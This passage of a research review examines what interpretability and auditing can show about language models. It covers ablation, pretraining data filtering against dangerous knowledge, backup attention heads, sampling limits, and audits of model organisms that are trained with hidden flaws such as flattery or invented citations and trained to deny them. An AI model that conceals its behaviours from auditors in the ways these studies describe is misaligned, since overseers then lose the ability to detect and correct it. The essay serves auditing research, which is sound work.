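The broadest comparison across training data, *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), measured skills rather than circuits. It tested models on 91 simple tasks at about 20 points during their first trillion tokens of training. The tasks included copying a word, changing a verb to its "-ing" form, naming a country's capital, and combinations such as translating a word and then reversing its letters. A skill counted as learned once accuracy passed 80%.

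The researchers ranked the skills by when each model learned them and compared the rankings for 45 pairs of models. The average correlation was 0.81. The models learned copying first and multistep arithmetic much later. The table gives some of the pairs.

| Pair of models | Same training data? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B and Pythia 1.4B | No | 0.92 |
| Amber 7B and Crystal 7B | No | 0.87 |
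| OLMo-2 1B and OLMo-2 13B | Largely | 0.72 |
| OLMo-2 13B and Pythia 410M | No | 0.64 |

Amber and Crystal are the most useful pair because they come from the same project and have the same number of parameters, but Amber's data are mostly natural language and Crystal's contain much more code. Across all the pairs, sharing a training set seems to have made almost no difference. The average correlation is 0.82 for the nine pairs within the OLMo-2 and Pythia families and 0.81 for the other 36. Differences in model size appear to matter more.

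Some of this agreement is unsurprising because the tasks vary greatly in difficulty, and almost any learner would copy a word before it could do multistep arithmetic. The correlations also fell substantially when the researchers defined learning relative to each model's own best score. Models that learn tasks in the same order may still use different mechanisms. Liu and colleagues suggest that a circuit plausibly forms when a model passes the threshold, but they did not compare circuits between models.

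Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found a similar regularity in how models predict words. Early in training, predictions mostly follow the overall frequency of each word. They then follow the frequencies of word pairs, and later those of longer sequences. The same progression occurred in models trained on The Pile, in models trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and in two architectures that are not transformers.

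The researchers counted these frequencies in each model's own training text, so the result that held across models was the relationship between data and behaviour. Two models could go through identical phases and still make different predictions, because different words are common in their data.

The order in which models learn skills is also a poor predictor of whether a model will learn a particular skill at all. Chan and colleagues' small models, for example, never learned to compare countries' areas when their training data contained too little relevant text.

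The work of Harrasse and colleagues is still the best-controlled study of internal structure. They measured how many features the languages share and traced circuits for individual sentences in models trained on different shares of English. The circuits had the same layered structure in each mixture, but their details varied. Some circuits in the model trained on 90% English lacked the group of English features that otherwise appeared in late layers. Some of the published examples use different sentences for different mixtures, so the choice of sentence could explain part of this variation.

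Circuits can also have a similar structure in models trained on different languages, according to a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues that Trott cites, which would be a correspondence of relation. Correspondence of position is much less likely, since Fittschen and colleagues found that induction heads could form in different places even when the attention weights started out the same.

Comparisons of whole representations suggest that models partly agree. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) scored how widely each dimension of a model's representation recurs in other models. The average was 0.196 for 162 trained models and about 0.03 for a representation taken directly from the pixels, so the images alone do not explain the agreement. However, an average over so many models cannot show which differences in training data matter.

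*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) compared models by checking whether an input had the same nearest neighbours in each. The models usually agreed more when the comparison used features from sparse autoencoders instead of the original activations, especially if the models had different training objectives or processed different kinds of data, such as images and text. Two autoencoders for a single model can share less than half their features, but two sets of features can give similar neighbours without matching one to one, because an input's neighbours depend on all its active features together.

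### Which findings carry over

Findings about function are most likely to hold for models trained on other data when the function is useful for almost any text. Continuing a repeated sequence is the best example, since its circuits also transferred between all the prompt variants that Rai and colleagues tried. Even so, the training data must contain enough repetition to make this function useful.

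The order in which simple skills appear seems to hold across common mixtures of text and code. The geometry of strongly correlated features, such as the months of the year, should also appear in other models if their training texts share the correlations. There is much less reason to expect another model to have an attention head in the same position, the same individual autoencoder features, or a neuron that matches a label chosen by looking at one collection of text.

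It is harder to tell whether findings about modularity generalize. The divisions between languages and code, and between kinds of reasoning, each appeared in several models, so they hold across some differences in training data. But all of these models were trained on broad mixtures of text, so a model trained on a single domain may not have the same divisions. Similarly, a result from a small network trained on an artificial task does not necessarily apply to a language model.

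A finding is easier to apply to a new model if researchers know what conditions produce it. For example, if they know how much repetition induction heads require, they can look for that repetition in the new model's training data, provided the developer has published it. If they know only that a certain head copies text in Pythia, they have to search the new model for a similar head. Automated methods make this search less work, but the result will still depend on the prompts used.

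## What an auditor can conclude about a model trained on mixed web text

An auditor has to reach conclusions about one particular model, usually one trained on trillions of tokens of mixed web text whose contents the developer has said little about. The auditor may want to claim that the model no longer has a dangerous ability, that a certain component is responsible for a behaviour, or that a search for hidden flaws found none. All three claims rest on assumptions that are hard to check.

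### "The model no longer has this ability"

Ablation can support this claim only if the ability relies on parts of the model that other abilities don't use. Languages come closest to meeting this condition. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) found that disabling the neurons most important for Chinese hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models tested. Disabling the English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five, so only those five showed a full double dissociation. The test used 44 sentences per language and may have missed small differences in the other 12 models. School subjects separate less cleanly, so an auditor may not find any parts that can be disabled without harming other subjects.

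Even a successful ablation can be incomplete. When Armstrong and colleagues disabled 2% of a model's neurons, the damage to the target language was on average 72% or 94% of the largest damage they saw with larger sets of neurons (the paper gives both figures). Ablation also leaves the weights in place, so the ability returns when the ablation stops.

A developer can instead keep the relevant text out of the training data. This doesn't require the ability to be stored in a separate part of the model, because the model should never learn it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents about biological threats. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents. They observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

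On the standard four-choice test of the knowledge that filtering targeted, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% by chance. An auditor who relied on that test could mistake this shortcut for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately, and the filtered models scored at about chance on that version.

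The effects of filtering also lasted longer than those of methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the other methods withstood. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid the suppression but had no effect on the filtered models. This suggests that auditors could train a model on unrelated text and, if an ability returns, conclude that it had been suppressed rather than removed.

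Ten thousand steps may not be much protection in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that this much training would cost less than $100 if suitable text is available. O'Brien and colleagues think the text is the real obstacle, since the test they used and its accompanying data cost more than $200,000 to make.

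Maiwald and colleagues also filtered viral proteins out of the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. In their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, the correlation between the predicted and measured effects of mutations fell by 0.124 for viral proteins and hardly changed for others. Further training on the missing protein families restored almost all the lost performance and cost about $80 at most.

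Filtering a topic out of the training data does not always remove the model's knowledge of it. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tested a filter at Anthropic for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It lowered accuracy on questions about such weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance and filtering removed 2.9 of those points, leaving two thirds of the measurable knowledge.

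Documents about one subject can contain a little text relevant to another. Rathi and Radford (2026) point out in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. They filtered individual tokens about medicine while trying to preserve biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, became as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, it was as bad as an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth of the computing power. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models.

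A developer can also actively suppress an ability during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents, then used some of them at regular intervals to train the model to predict medical text worse. They measured how many tokens of further training on medical papers each model needed to match an unfiltered one. At about 1 billion parameters, the suppressed model needed 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million for a model trained with filtering alone. In their smallest model, suppression increased the number of tokens needed only threefold over filtering alone.

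Glarou and Jaggi found that starting the suppression later made the ability harder to restore, but in larger models an early start did less damage to biology and general knowledge. They suggest that a model's representations of medicine are not yet distinct from its other representations early in training, and that larger models may separate them sooner. If so, how cleanly a developer can suppress an ability depends on how modular the model already is. They did not check this by examining neurons or subspaces.

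None of these methods stops a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. They also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as producing toxic text, which a model can pick up from many sources. An auditor can reasonably report that a filtered model failed certain tests, without help in the prompt, after a stated amount of further training. This is a much weaker claim than saying that the model lacks the ability.

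### "We found the component responsible"

The component may also serve other functions, as code neurons do in mathematics. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a study of Gemma 2B in which a single direction, representing whether a subject is singular or plural, drives verb agreement in both English and Spanish. An auditor who tested only English might label this direction part of the model's English grammar and not expect changes to it to affect Spanish.

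Other components may also be able to do the same job. The standard example is a task for GPT-2 in which Mary and John go to a store, John gives a drink to someone, and the model has to complete the sentence with "Mary". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" at 2.57. Removing all three heads changed it by only 0.28, because eight backup heads took over. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

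An auditor who relied on the first ablation alone would conclude that the three main heads hardly matter. Testing the backups one at a time in the intact model would make them look unimportant too. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) warns that such self-repair can lead researchers to misjudge both what a component does and how important it is.

Gong and colleagues find backups by measuring each candidate's effect twice:

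growth = (effect of ablating the candidate after removing the main heads) − (effect of ablating it in the intact model).

A backup should score highly, while a component that never matters should score about zero. This ranking separated the backups from other heads with a score of 0.941 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. Removing three other heads that did similar damage instead lowered the score to 0.40, so the method responds to which heads are missing and not just to the amount of damage. It requires the auditor to know the main component already, so it suits someone who claims to have found it.

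Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that a task has no single circuit. In GPT-2 they found two sets of connections, each about 4% of the total, that could do the Mary-and-John task perfectly when every connection outside the set was zeroed. The sets shared only 96 of 2,351 connections, about twice as many as random sets of the same sizes would share.

This is good evidence that more than one circuit can be sufficient for a task. It is weaker evidence that the intact model has two working ways of doing the task. When the researchers removed one set of connections and left everything else, including nearly all of the other set, accuracy fell to about 46%, no better than guessing between the two names. A search through more than 30,000 connections may also find combinations that can do a task but that the model does not normally use.

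The same ambiguity appears in networks small enough for researchers to check every possibility. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes networks trained on simple logical functions. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. So a more thorough search would not always settle which explanation is right.

Most methods for finding circuits explain why a model chose a single token, as Barez and colleagues note. Many behaviours that worry auditors, such as misleading a user over a long conversation, extend over hundreds of tokens. A component that affects the first word of a deceptive answer may have little effect on the rest. An auditor can still say that disabling a component reduced a behaviour by a certain amount on certain prompts, and list what else this damaged. To call it *the* component responsible, they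 would also need to look for backups and alternatives.

### "We looked and found nothing"

How much this claim is worth depends on how many inputs the auditor tried and how they chose them. Suppose a behaviour appears on a share p of inputs, and the auditor tests n inputs at random. The chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a behaviour that appears on one input in a million, this gives the following results.

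| Random inputs tested | Chance of seeing the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |

If a behaviour appears on a fraction p of random inputs, an auditor needs to test about 3/p inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it doesn't appear in n random inputs, the auditor can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. For 100,000 inputs, that limit is roughly one in 33,000. A service that handles a billion requests a day could still show the behaviour about 30,000 times a day.

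This calculation assumes that the auditor recognises the behaviour whenever it appears. If they miss half the cases, they need six million inputs instead of three million. An automatic detector that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand would also raise about 3,000 false alarms over three million inputs, compared with about three real cases. The inputs have to resemble those the model will receive in use, and they have to be independent, so 100,000 rewordings of one prompt would not count as 100,000 tests.

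An auditor who knows where to look needs far fewer tests. Suppose the behaviour appears on one input in a million, and only on legal questions in Finnish, which make up one input in 10,000. It then appears on one in a hundred of those questions, so testing 300 of them would have a 95% chance of revealing it. Information about the training data could give the auditor a reason to test Finnish law, for example if the model had seen very little of it or had seen it from only one source. But 300 clean answers about Finnish law would be almost no evidence about the model's behaviour on other subjects.

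In practice, auditors search for flaws deliberately, so the sampling formula doesn't apply. The important quantity is how often their methods find a flaw that exists. To measure this, researchers need models whose flaws they already know.

### Audits of models with planted flaws

A model organism is a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 of them from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and half from conversations that demonstrated it. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, using a weaker method for some and a stronger one for others. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a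 success if any guess was right.

The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers trained the flawed models. Averaged over the auditing tools, it was 51.3% for models that learned the flaw from documents and had weaker training against confessing it, and 22.2% for models that learned it from demonstrations and had stronger training against confessing it.

At these rates, a failed search can be weak evidence that a model has no flaw. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a flaw, and their method never raises a false alarm. If the method finds 51.3% of flaws, finding nothing lowers that chance to 5.1%. If it finds 22.2%, the chance only falls to 8.0%. Repeating the same audit helps less than running an independent one would, because the agent tends to miss the same flaws each time.

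Tools that read or changed the models' activations helped only sometimes. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, they raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the corresponding models trained on demonstrations, they raised it only from 33.5% to 34.4%. With the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools. They did clearly help in some cases. The agent discovered one document-trained model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts with a sparse autoencoder, compared with 1 of 16 with ordinary chat alone. The best tool overall used a second model to write varied passages for the audited model to continue, which raised success from 35.5% to 58.0% without looking inside the audited model.

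One reason to doubt that such results transfer to ordinary models is that narrow training can leave an unusually obvious trace. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 model organisms with the models they came from. They ran both versions on 10,000 random web texts and, at each of the first five tokens, calculated the average difference

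δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original),

where h is the list of activations in a middle layer. They then translated δ into words, or added it to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words were about cooking, although the web texts were not.

An AI agent with these clues identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the model organisms. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

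Minder and colleagues think the trace is a kind of overfitting. Every training example was about the same subject, so the model could reduce its loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the activations along δ with those of the original model. The fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and, in two of three cases, better at predicting ordinary text.

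If uniform training data causes the trace, more varied data should weaken it. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning examples reduced the trace substantially. With equal numbers of each, no agent could reliably identify even the broad subject of the fine-tuning. In some cases the models also learned the false facts less well, which may explain part of the reduction. Ordinary chatbot training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

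Data composition affects how easily auditors can find flaws in general-purpose models. A flaw that a model acquires from scattered examples in trillions of tokens of web text is unlikely to leave as clear a trace as one planted with 40,000 documents about cake. A method's success at finding planted flaws is therefore weak evidence that it would find natural ones.

Model organisms are usually defended on the grounds that they still let researchers compare tools, even if every tool would find fewer flaws in real models. I find this mostly convincing, but it assumes that the better tool stays better when the flaws change. In *AuditBench*, some tools that helped the agent with document-trained models made it worse on other models, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways. A tool's failure on a model organism may be more informative than its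 success, since a tool that misses an exaggerated flaw will probably miss a subtle one.

Researchers should also check that a model organism has its intended flaw. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests 13 *AuditBench* models against criteria fixed in advance. Each model had to show its intended behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the comparison model, Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed, so an auditor who found nothing in the other six might have been right.

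### What auditors can learn about the training data

With an open corpus, an auditor can count how often a subject appears and how often two properties occur together, and identify which combinations are missing. They can also look for repeated documents and check whether the audit's test questions were in the training data. These facts bear most directly on modularity and shortcuts.

Open data also allow experiments. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered and unfiltered models so researchers could study how missing data change a model's mechanisms as well as its answers. *Bergson* (2026) describes a tool that estimates which training tokens contributed to an ability. Its developers trained one of the filtered models further on biology text, then repeated that training without the 10% of tokens the tool rated most influential. The loss on the relevant test rose by 0.062, compared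 with 0.003 when they removed the same number of tokens at random.

Most auditors have much less information. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful text, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. Without those details, an outside auditor can't verify a claim of filtering.

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Providers use the European Commission's template to list the main datasets, the web domains that supplied the most content and the approximate amount of text. Amounts are reported in bands, and the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would fall in the same band as a corpus a thousand times smaller.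 California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, also requires a summary and lets developers give dataset sizes as general ranges.

An auditor can learn from such summaries that a model was trained on a certain forum or code collection, but not how often the developer repeated it or whether two properties ever occurred apart. If the developer cooperates, the auditor could ask for those counts in the few domains that matter most to the audit, without needing the whole corpus.

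### What an audit report should state

Readers of an audit need to know what each conclusion depends on. If an auditor repeated Armstrong and colleagues' ablation of Chinese neurons in Mistral 7B, for example, the report could include the following entries.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Training data known | The developer has not published the mixture, so the share of Chinese is unknown |
| Probing set | Segments of 512 tokens from one collection of Chinese text, with English, Spanish and code for comparison |
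| Level of modularity tested | Sets of neurons (2% of the total), but not subspaces |
| Baselines | The same number of random neurons; no untrained network and no search for backups |
| Untested domains | Understanding Chinese without writing it, other languages, and recovery after further training |

These entries would support a claim about how well the model predicts Chinese text, but not a claim that it no longer understands Chinese.
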